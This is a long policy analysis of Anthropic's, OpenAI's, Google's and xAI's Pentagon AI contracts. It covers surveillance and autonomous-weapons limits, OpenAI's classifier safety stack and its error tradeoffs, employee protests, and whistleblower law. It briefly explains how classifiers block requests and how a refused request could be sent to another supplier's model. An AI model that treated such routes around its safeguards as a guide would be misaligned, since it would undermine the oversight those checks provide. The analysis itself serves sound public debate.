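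How much power a written limit gives a company depends mostly on whether the customer has an alternative. When Claude was the only advanced model in Maven, the Pentagon could not quickly replace it, so Anthropic's terms mattered a great deal. With ChatGPT and Grok in the same system, one company's refusal disrupts the Pentagon's work much less. Signing up several suppliers was therefore a better answer to the veto problem than a designation, but it also means that one company's red line can achieve little alone. Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it opposed, but the law and other suppliers' terms, including OpenAI's, now determine whether the Pentagon can pursue those uses with other models.

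### Whether the promise would last

A company's new chief executive can rewrite its usage policy. Anthropic had already loosened its policy for national security customers, and it gave up most of the remaining restrictions during the talks. It told the court that dropping the last two "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That may be sincere, but it does not bind Amodei's successors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh social aims against profit but doesn't oblige them to keep any particular prohibition.

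People who support the red lines should worry that Anthropic might drop them after a change of leadership or a bad year. The Pentagon has the opposite worry, that a new leader might add more. A signed contract helps with both, because neither side can change it alone. But it has to contain the prohibitions, not just refer to whatever policy the company has at the time. Contracts also end, and Anthropic's 2025 award was for only two years. The parties can agree to remove a prohibition at any time, and with a classified deployment the public might never find out.

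This is a serious weakness if the aim is to protect Americans from surveillance for decades, and Amodei's own argument that the law has fallen behind supports changing the law. A written limit is more useful as a stopgap. It can hold for the length of a contract while Congress decides, and it makes a buyer that wants the forbidden use, or the freedom to pursue it, say so openly.

### The industry association's warning

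The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, warns that the September ruling could turn the 2018 Act into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". Its members have an interest, since they sell to the government and want to keep control of their terms, but the problem is real. Ordinary software licences let the supplier suspend an account after a missed payment, for instance, or cap the number of users. On the majority's definition, each of these could "deny" the customer a function. Henderson objected that, under that definition, a contractor willing to enforce terms the Pentagon finds too restrictive would be certain to "manipulate" the product, not merely at risk of doing so.

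The government can fairly reply that the secretary must still find an exclusion necessary for national security, and that a secretary who blacklisted companies over payment terms would soon run out of suppliers. But the threat of exclusion can put pressure on companies even if no one carries it out. A company that refuses a term now has to consider that it might lose all its defence work, including subcontracts, and not just the contract under discussion. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued similarly in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

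The ruling also matters for technical safeguards, because a filter that blocks a request "declines to grant or allow" it far more directly than a contract clause does. A developer that relies on filters therefore needs the Pentagon's consent at least as much as Anthropic did.

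## The view that developers should keep technical control

Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to the company's two prohibitions, or stop a breach by technical means. OpenAI says it can do both. In its agreement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, and it relies on software it runs itself to block the uses it objects to. On this view, the government decides what is lawful and how to fight, but the developer controls how its own model behaves.

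### OpenAI's case

OpenAI has three red lines for the use of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Its statement of 28 February, updated on 2 March, lists four protections: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, cleared OpenAI staff stay involved, and the contract itself sets limits.

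Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, defended this approach in a public question session that weekend. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," she wrote (Jeremy Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Fortune, 2026). A filter can stop a request before the model answers, whereas a usage policy has no effect on a user who ignores it until somebody notices. Her colleague Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because a supplier always depends somewhat on how the Pentagon reads the terms.

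OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was terrified of a world in which AI companies "act like they have more power than the government", and also of one in which the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. He said he had moved quickly to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms. Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed". OpenAI began negotiating on the Wednesday and signed on the Friday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi.

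Thezvi objected that Anthropic already had what OpenAI was presenting as new. By his account, which drew on public and private sources, Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests, and Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. The later court record contradicts his main point, because Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything. If OpenAI's safety stack works as the company describes, it is a real difference between the two deals.

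### How a classifier would stop a request

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that developers train on examples of allowed and forbidden requests. It scores each prompt an analyst submits by how closely the prompt resembles the forbidden examples. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or flags it for human review. Many systems run a similar check on the model's answer. According to Kahn, OpenAI's safeguards will include classifiers that refuse prompts and may include extra training that makes the model itself less likely to cross a red line.

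The developer has to choose the classifier's threshold, and any threshold will produce errors. Suppose military staff send 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly stops one in a thousand of the others would block 18 forbidden requests and about 100 legitimate ones. A stricter threshold would catch more of the 20 but also block more legitimate requests. These numbers are invented, but if forbidden requests are rare, as they probably are, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks will be legitimate.

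A classifier also has only the text of a request to go on, and the same text can serve different purposes. A request to list the phones near a certain building last Tuesday might be meant to find a foreign agent or to identify people at a protest. The cleared engineers could help if they can see enough of the work to ask what a request is for. Whether they can is covered later, under monitoring.

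### The weapons clauses

Under the text OpenAI published, the Pentagon will not use the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" rules out a system in which the model alone directs the weapon. It does not clearly rule out a model that picks targets for an officer to approve, or one that turns an officer's orders into instructions for a weapon. OpenAI had already agreed to supply something like the second. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that the company joined a team in a $100 million Pentagon challenge on drone swarms, where its models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy.

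The condition about human control matters more, because it ties the prohibition to rules that the Pentagon largely writes for itself. Existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may not be the same as human control. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not prohibit using the model to direct it.

The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities, and it does not mention social credit. Another sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, which would be pointless if the agreement excluded all such systems.

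OpenAI nevertheless says it is "confident" that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons. That confidence must rest mainly on the safety stack and the cloud-only rule, because the contract language is too conditional to support it. Bloomberg notes that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making, although operators can cut them off more easily if something goes wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud limit made no difference because the military would run such a system from the cloud anyway.

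### The surveillance clauses

The February text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", where "U.S. persons" covers citizens and permanent residents. It did not prohibit monitoring under some constraint, or analysis of information that government lawyers do not consider private. Critics immediately asked about the location and spending records that agencies buy from data brokers, a practice that Fortune (2026) described as a potential gap in the law. "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," Mulligan replied, though she maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

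Two days later OpenAI published new wording that did address purchased data. Under it, the models "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons. The Pentagon also "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The new text does not contain the word "mass", so on its face it protects even a single American, and in that respect it is stricter than Anthropic's red line. Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called it a significant improvement in a comment that thezvi reproduced. He was confused about why the Pentagon would accept it after trying to "nuke" Anthropic for asking for something very similar.

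The wording still has gaps. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" appears to leave out surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task, a worry Anthropic had also raised about Claude. AI researcher Jeremy Howard, relaying a lawyer's informal opinion, noted that intent is also harder to prove than negligence or recklessness. A unit that carelessly let a model profile Americans might not have broken the agreement.

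The clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman says could mean either that the ban agrees with the law or that it covers only what the law already prohibits. She thinks the structure of the agreement favours the second, narrower reading, under which the Pentagon decides what the law means. *Tech Policy Press* argues that by insisting on "any lawful purpose" over a ban on mass surveillance in the negotiations, the Pentagon implied that some mass surveillance is legal. OpenAI, however, reports that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. Both can be true if the two sides define mass surveillance differently, and OpenAI's published extracts contain no definition.

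Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer looking for a way around the March wording. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law on spying inside the United States, which gives "surveillance" a technical meaning centred on intercepting communications. A search through purchased location data would fall outside that meaning. "Tracking" and "monitoring" imply following somebody over time, so those terms would not cover a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque. Carson did not say the Pentagon would argue this, and he thought the language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith.

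His argument about surveillance seems weak, because the clause expressly mentions commercially acquired information, and that mention would have little purpose if using such data could never count as surveillance. His argument about one-off searches is harder to answer. A court might reject it, but only OpenAI could easily bring the case, and the company would first have to learn about the search.

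Another clause bars the use of the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That Act restricts the use of soldiers as police but has exceptions, which also apply under the agreement.

The exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would keep the models from the National Security Agency and from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which Kahn reports is believed to have bought commercial data on Americans. The exclusion is not in the contract language OpenAI quotes, so its legal force is unclear. It may not cover intelligence officers who work in combatant commands or the armed services, since they do not belong to a separate agency. The February text has a paragraph on "intelligence activities", which suggests the parties expected some intelligence work. The two sides could lift the exclusion through a new agreement,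 which might be secret.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

Many of these limits depend on other rules, but OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot weaken the limits by changing those rules. According to the company, the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and use of the models must meet those standards even if the government later relaxes them. Mulligan said one reason for listing the laws in the contract was to protect against future changes.

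The published text gives this claim little support. It specifies a dated version of only one rule, Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023, in the sentence on testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The years given for the National Security Act of 1947 and the 1978 surveillance law identify the statutes, which Congress has amended many times, not particular versions of them. The text also cites Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, which a president can rewrite alone.

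Outside readers disagreed about which parts of the contract, if any, are fixed. "DOW can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants," Bullock wrote, but he thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. Thezvi was confident that the surveillance paragraph did not preserve current law, and saw a better case that the dated directive was fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that drew on readers' research into national security law, concluded that OpenAI's intention to fix the law at the date of signing "is not how contract law usually works". An unpublished clause could settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. Without one, there is a good case only for the testing requirement being fixed, and President Trump has since ordered Hegseth to update the directive it comes from.

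### Google's and xAI's terms

Google amended its contract with the Pentagon on 27 April to allow classified work. The company and a Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), but neither released the text. The details come from The Information, a technology news site that cited one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

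The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons, without "appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's text, and may be only advice. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, which would permit mass surveillance with human oversight. The word "appropriate" also gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Anthropic's lawyers had objected to a similar phrase, "as appropriate", in the terms the Pentagon offered the company, because they thought it would let the department disregard the restrictions. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one way, because it expressly includes "target selection"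 among the uses that need human oversight.

Google also has to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

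Google's arrangement has some advantages. Commanders can have a filter changed if it blocks legitimate work, and the government is clearly responsible for each use. Google can still decline particular projects. Tom's Hardware reports that it left the drone-swarm challenge in February after an internal ethics review. But under an "any lawful" licence, the Pentagon does not have to propose each new use of Gemini as a separate project, so Google may never get the chance to review it.

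Less is known about xAI. Bloomberg reported in February that the Pentagon had made a deal to run Grok on its classified cloud, but neither side has published the terms. Altman, whose company competes with xAI, predicted to his staff that another company, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." The May announcement that covered SpaceX, xAI's parent, allowed "lawful operational use" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026) and mentioned no other limit.

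The table compares the four companies. Anthropic's row describes the terms it had and wanted to keep.

| Company | Limit | Who interprets it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Court record: no mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Tillipman: Anthropic sought explicit bans that did not depend on the Pentagon's reading of the law | Court record: Anthropic, by contract only |
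| OpenAI | OpenAI: no intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes decisions, where rules require a human | Tillipman: the Pentagon | OpenAI: OpenAI, through its safety stack, cleared staff and right to terminate |
| Google | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, from an anonymous source: no domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight | Inference from the veto clause in the Washington Examiner: the Pentagon | Axios, citing The Information: Google runs filters but adjusts them at the government's request |
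| xAI | DefenseScoop, on the May announcement: "lawful operational use" | Inference from the same phrase: the Pentagon | Neither party has said |

### If the safety stack blocks a lawful use

OpenAI's red lines are absolute, but the matching contract clauses have conditions. Suppose the Pentagon wants the model to direct interceptors against a drone swarm, and no rule requires human control in that situation. The published clause would allow this, but if OpenAI had built its classifier around the red line, the system would refuse. Mistaken refusals of ordinary work would cause the same conflict with the contract much more often.

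OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees on 27 February that if the model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. Goldman relied on a person at the meeting and a written summary. Altman repeated the point in March, according to a transcript described in Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. The extracts that OpenAI published do not contain this promise.

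Tillipman thinks the published text leaves the question unresolved, but she expects the Pentagon to want lawful use to prevail, based on her reading of Hegseth's January memorandum. She also notes that Altman hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". A company with a firm contractual right to refuse would not need to rely on the government's patience. Trump's June order against suppliers blocking military AI strengthens her case.

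Thezvi describes a legal theory that would further weaken OpenAI's position. Some people involved in the negotiations believed that once a developer accepts "all lawful use", it may not deliberately build a filter that refuses lawful requests. The developer would need a specific prohibition in the contract to justify each refusal. Thezvi does not vouch for the theory, but if it is right, technical control cannot replace the written limits that Anthropic fought for. OpenAI would then have a fairly strong case for blocking deliberate domestic surveillance, which the March wording prohibits, but a much weaker one for blocking autonomous weapons.

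Even so, technical control may matter more in practice than the contract suggests. *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that OpenAI's control over its cloud deployment and safeguards may restrict the Pentagon more than the express terms Anthropic sought. When a model refuses a request, the refusal takes effect immediately, and the Pentagon must act to get round it. It could complain, negotiate or threaten to leave. Because it has several suppliers, it could also send the same request to Grok.

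The Pentagon's democratic objection to Anthropic also applies to filters. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," yet somebody at OpenAI has to decide what the classifier treats as surveillance. That decision could stop a lawful operation, and it would be harder for outsiders to examine than a written clause. Civil liberties groups distrust the arrangement for a different reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that "secret agreements and technical assurances" have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

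### Changes since March

OpenAI has announced no further amendment since 2 March, though the May agreement may have changed the terms. In September the company's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the signed agreement allows no use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". He left out the word "independently" and the condition about human control, which are both in the published text. Either he was summarising loosely or the signed text is stricter.

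OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. The group could decide what happens when a filter blocks a lawful request, or at least whom an officer should call. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have announced a meeting or a list of members by early December.

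## The view of employees who oppose the work or want a say in it

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI have objected to military deals since February 2026. Some want their company to refuse all classified work, arguing that nobody at the company could detect a harmful use. Others would accept the work if it had enforceable limits and staff had a say in it. The same letter can make both demands, but a company could agree to enforceable limits and still take every classified contract it is offered.

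### The letters of February and April 2026

In the last days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the letter urged both companies to keep refusing the use of their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". These were Anthropic's two red lines, and the letter did not rule out other military work.

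The signers also wrote of the negotiations, "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They hoped to counter this tactic by showing each company's staff where the others stood. The letter had just over 200 names, some of them anonymous, on the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). It later reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

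OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on 27 February, and Google signed two months later. Both knew Anthropic's position because Amodei had published his refusal, so a lack of information can't have been the main reason the companies decided differently. When one company refuses a contract, its rivals can take it.

In April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). They asked him to "reject any classified workloads", because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (The Irish Times, *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026). They also wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge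 Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026).

In the April letter, the signers also asked Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board, with employees on it, to evaluate proposed military deals (Quartz, *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon*, 2026). These requests suggest that the signers don't oppose all military work.

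Employees who want Google to refuse classified work are right that it can't guarantee a customer uses Gemini well if it can't see the use, and that only staying out would give that guarantee. But this is a very high standard, which would stop Google from helping to translate intercepted messages or plan supply convoys because someone else on the same network might do something worse. Google would avoid taking part in the harm but not necessarily prevent it, since the Pentagon could give the same task to ChatGPT or Grok. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who called Google's contract limits "aspirational", signed the letter although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was not the right line, only better than having none.

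### Who would know, and who would answer

Employees who object to the deals keep raising problems of accountability. For lethal and operational uses, their concerns amount to these questions:

- Who knows when a model has helped to choose a target?
- Who may refuse to take part?
- Who answers for an error?
- Who tells the people who built the model?

The military can find out whether a model contributed to a strike if it keeps the logs, but the developer may never learn. Even Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike, and an ordinary engineer would know less.

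A soldier must disobey a clearly unlawful order, but an engineer whose model runs on a closed network never receives an order that she could refuse. Her choice comes much earlier, when a manager asks her to make the model better at reading images or following long instructions, and nobody can tell her then what the improvement will be used for. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous DeepMind researcher as saying that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

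Officially, the chain of command is responsible for errors, and American courts rarely let victims of combat sue a military supplier. But a commander who approved a bad target from a list may reasonably say he relied on the software. The DeepMind researcher saw "huge risks" because Google supplies general-purpose models that it has not trained or evaluated specifically for such purposes.

No known arrangement gives the people who build the AI systems any information about how the military uses them. Engineers without a clearance could not lawfully receive an account of a classified strike, though they could receive a yearly count of incidents with the details removed. Google did not even tell its staff that it had signed the Pentagon deal. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he found out at 11:45 p.m. through a group on Signal, the messaging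 app. The anonymous researcher told Nolan that many colleagues were still unaware of the deal.

### Project Maven and the promises that followed

Google employees had won a similar fight in 2018. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* recounts that about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned. Management resisted at first but then let the contract lapse.

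Google published AI principles afterwards. It promised not to build or supply AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help injure them, or for surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, already had a broader promise. According to its co-founder Demis Hassabis, the sale agreement said that none of its technology would serve "military or intelligence purposes". In 2018 DeepMind and Hassabis also signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

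On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments on national security. He later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that the two statements cannot both be true. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs each project's benefits against its harms, but the 2018 principles had ruled out some uses in advance. Staff can hold a company to a list of forbidden uses much more easily than to a promise to use its judgement.

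Google's military business was growing well before the principles changed. It won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, and Gemini later became available to about three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. At a meeting in January 2026, managers told DeepMind staff that more such agreements were coming (Quartz). On 27 April, the day the employees sent their letter, Google amended its contract to allow classified work.

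### Why employees have less leverage

Nearly 5 per cent of a workforce of about 85,000 supported the 2018 petition. By the anonymous researcher's estimate, the April letter had around 1,000 signatures by early May 2026, equal to about half of one per cent of the parent company's almost 200,000 employees. The difference is partly because people in 2018 could object to a particular project they had heard about, whereas in April many did not know that negotiations were under way.

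Laura Nolan (not the Fortune reporter of the same surname), who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company also made it harder for employees to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also blames layoffs and the hope that AI will replace some engineers. She added that tech workers had never organised well because employers had usually treated them well.

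The market changed too. In 2018 Google could give up one contract and lose little else. By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused. An executive facing a threat that large may accept some resignations. This seems a stronger explanation than the closed mailing lists, because OpenAI's staff could organise fairly easily and their company still signed.

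Protest still had some effect. OpenAI published stronger surveillance wording within days of the backlash, and Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", though customers were also boycotting ChatGPT. In March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuits. The New York Times reported that the brief worried some officials, who already hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. Employees can therefore make their company look like a risky supplier, which may slow a deal but also gives managers a reason to discourage dissent.

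A few researchers may have far more power than most employees. Turner focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and joined the brief for Anthropic. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed, and he infers from the weak contract that Dean never did. That inference is shaky, because Dean could have made the threat privately and failed. Dean left Google in August during the changes that Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes. Turner has acknowledged that no public evidence connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

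### People who resigned

Turner left DeepMind on 9 June. He had given Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Hassabis asked senior staff to evaluate it, but they never gave an answer. "Once Google signed the Pentagon deal, I just couldn't do any more work," Turner wrote. He concluded that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm" and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. He would accept military work under enforceable limits.

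Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, had broader objections to the work itself. She joined in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids. As she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military, she began to doubt her place at the company. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working and used sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October.

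*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Liguori's letter to colleagues, in which she urged them to "stay human". "I no longer believe that our technology will have a net positive impact", she wrote, and she called the race to deploy AI agents in present society "a terrible idea". Stricter contract terms might have kept Turner at Google for a while but would probably not have satisfied Liguori.

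It is unclear how many others have left over the deal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report from October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. In the summer, Turner knew of only one other person who had left because of it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who said management had "lost its moral compass".

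The February agreement also cost OpenAI its head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined in late 2024. According to Fortune, she objected to domestic surveillance "without judicial oversight" and lethal autonomy "without human authorization". In March, Fortune referred to "at least one" departure, so others may have left without saying why.

### The union drive at DeepMind

To make the protest more permanent, DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google on 5 May to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Only CWU members at DeepMind took part in the vote to unionise, according to Fortune (2026), though some headlines said that 98 per cent of DeepMind's British staff had voted for it.

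The Google DeepMind workers want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore its promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools (Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*). They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Concern about Gaza prompted much of the campaign, so changing the Pentagon contract alone would not resolve the dispute.

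Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on 20 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* quotes a spokesperson calling this "a standard next step". If talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise them, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

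*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that at the start of December a vote was approaching on whether the union would represent about 1,200 employees in London. The organisers hope more than half the office will take part. Employees told Steinhorn that managers first argued that unions were undemocratic and now say staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on.

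Google's legal point looks correct. Recognition through the Committee requires an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists only those subjects. Google would have to agree voluntarily to discuss anything else. British law protects strikes only if they concern matters such as working conditions, so the organisers are wise to ask for a personal right to refuse tasks as well as an end to the contracts. A right of refusal would let people keep their jobs without working on projects they consider wrong. It would be less help to people working on a general model like Gemini, because almost any improvement to it might eventually help a military user.

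Liguori thinks the staff have more power than the law alone gives them, because the models need constant maintenance and the companies "cannot afford strikes". She told Steinhorn, though, that a strike was not close. Employees also told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. Laura Nolan's picture of a weakened workforce differs partly because she was describing the whole industry, and DeepMind's researchers are unusually hard to replace.

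### What management and supporters of the work reply

Google told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" works with the American military and intends to continue, Nolan reports. Hassabis has defended having a seat "at the table" as a way to help decide safety questions. Turner answers that this influence produced no binding limit in the case where it mattered most. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but Google hasn't explained what, if anything, its executives obtained.

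Management also has a democratic argument, like the Pentagon's about Amodei, that voters did not elect the 600 Google employees. Those employees don't speak for the rest of the company either. This is a good reason not to let a petition decide military policy, but it does little to justify stopping employees from refusing to work on a project, because the Pentagon remains free to find another engineer or supplier.

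Employees who support defence work have been less visible, and no public survey shows how many there are. The great majority of Google's staff signed neither letter, but people stay silent for many reasons, such as fearing for their jobs or not having heard of the deal. Some of OpenAI's staff have defended the work openly, including Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak, who preferred technical safeguards to a usage policy. One argument for staying is that if the employees most worried about misuse all leave, the work will go to people who worry less. That argument is much stronger at a company that gives its engineers real control over safeguards, as OpenAI says it does, than at Google, which has to adjust its filters when the government asks.

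### What whistleblower law protects

Steinhorn calls Liguori a whistleblower, but the document Liguori made public was DeepMind's employment contract, which bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. "Criticism is not disparagement," she said, and DeepMind is now considering changing the clause. An engineer who discovered misuse on a classified network would be in a much harder position. American law can protect her if she reports it through approved channels. If she gives classified details to a journalist, prosecutors can charge her under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence.

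The main statute protecting employees of Pentagon contractors, 10 U.S.C. 4701, forbids a company to punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. She may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, a court, or the managers at her company who investigate misconduct. The statute gives her no new right to disclose classified information, so she must also make sure the recipient may lawfully receive it. Because the statute refers to contracts and grants, lawyers could dispute whether it covers the Other Transaction agreements that the AI companies signed in 2025.

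Different rules apply to work for the intelligence agencies. In 2018 Congress extended whistleblower protection to employees of the agencies' contractors, covering reports to inspectors general, agency heads and the congressional intelligence committees, among others. But it left enforcement to the executive branch, so an employee who suffers retaliation cannot rely on an ordinary lawsuit. She may also lose her clearance, and with it her job. The law forbids officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation, but courts are very reluctant to review clearance decisions.

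These statutes mostly protect reports of wrongdoing, and "any lawful use" narrows what counts as wrongdoing. Suppose a cleared Google engineer learns that the Pentagon is lawfully using Gemini in a way that the contract says it "should not". Even if she is certain that her company opposes the use, the law may not protect her for reporting it. Engineers without a clearance will rarely learn enough to report anything. The cleared OpenAI engineers working alongside the military are best placed to use these laws, but Hegseth's changes to the inspector general's complaints process mean that they may have to give their names.

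Under British law, a contract can't stop DeepMind's London staff from making a legally protected disclosure, even if it has a non-disparagement clause. But a disclosure isn't protected if making it is a crime. A 2025 California law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

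## The view that a standing review body should check the contracts

An engineer worried about a classified contract can lawfully ask few people about it. Alex Turner, the researcher who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, wanted a permanent group of senior staff to read such contracts before the company signs them and tell the chief executive whether a deal crosses a line the company has set. Turner wrote the plan for Google in March 2026 and later published a version for any AI company, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). The framework combines written limits like Anthropic's with technical control like OpenAI's, and adds people whose job is to notice when either fails.

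### The two standards

Turner's Standard 1 bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets unless "appropriate human control is exercised over each specific engagement decision". An identifiable, legally accountable person must form an independent judgement about the target and the danger to bystanders. If the software proposes targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly, the system fails the standard even if an officer approves each one. The rule also covers non-lethal force and models that are one component of someone else's targeting software. Claude's role in Maven would therefore have needed review, although Anthropic's own red lines allowed it.

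The standard has an exception for automated defences against weapons or drones already in flight towards people or property. The exception covers the drone swarm scenario that Under Secretary Michael put to Anthropic, so that case is decided in advance. It does not cover a strike on the launcher.

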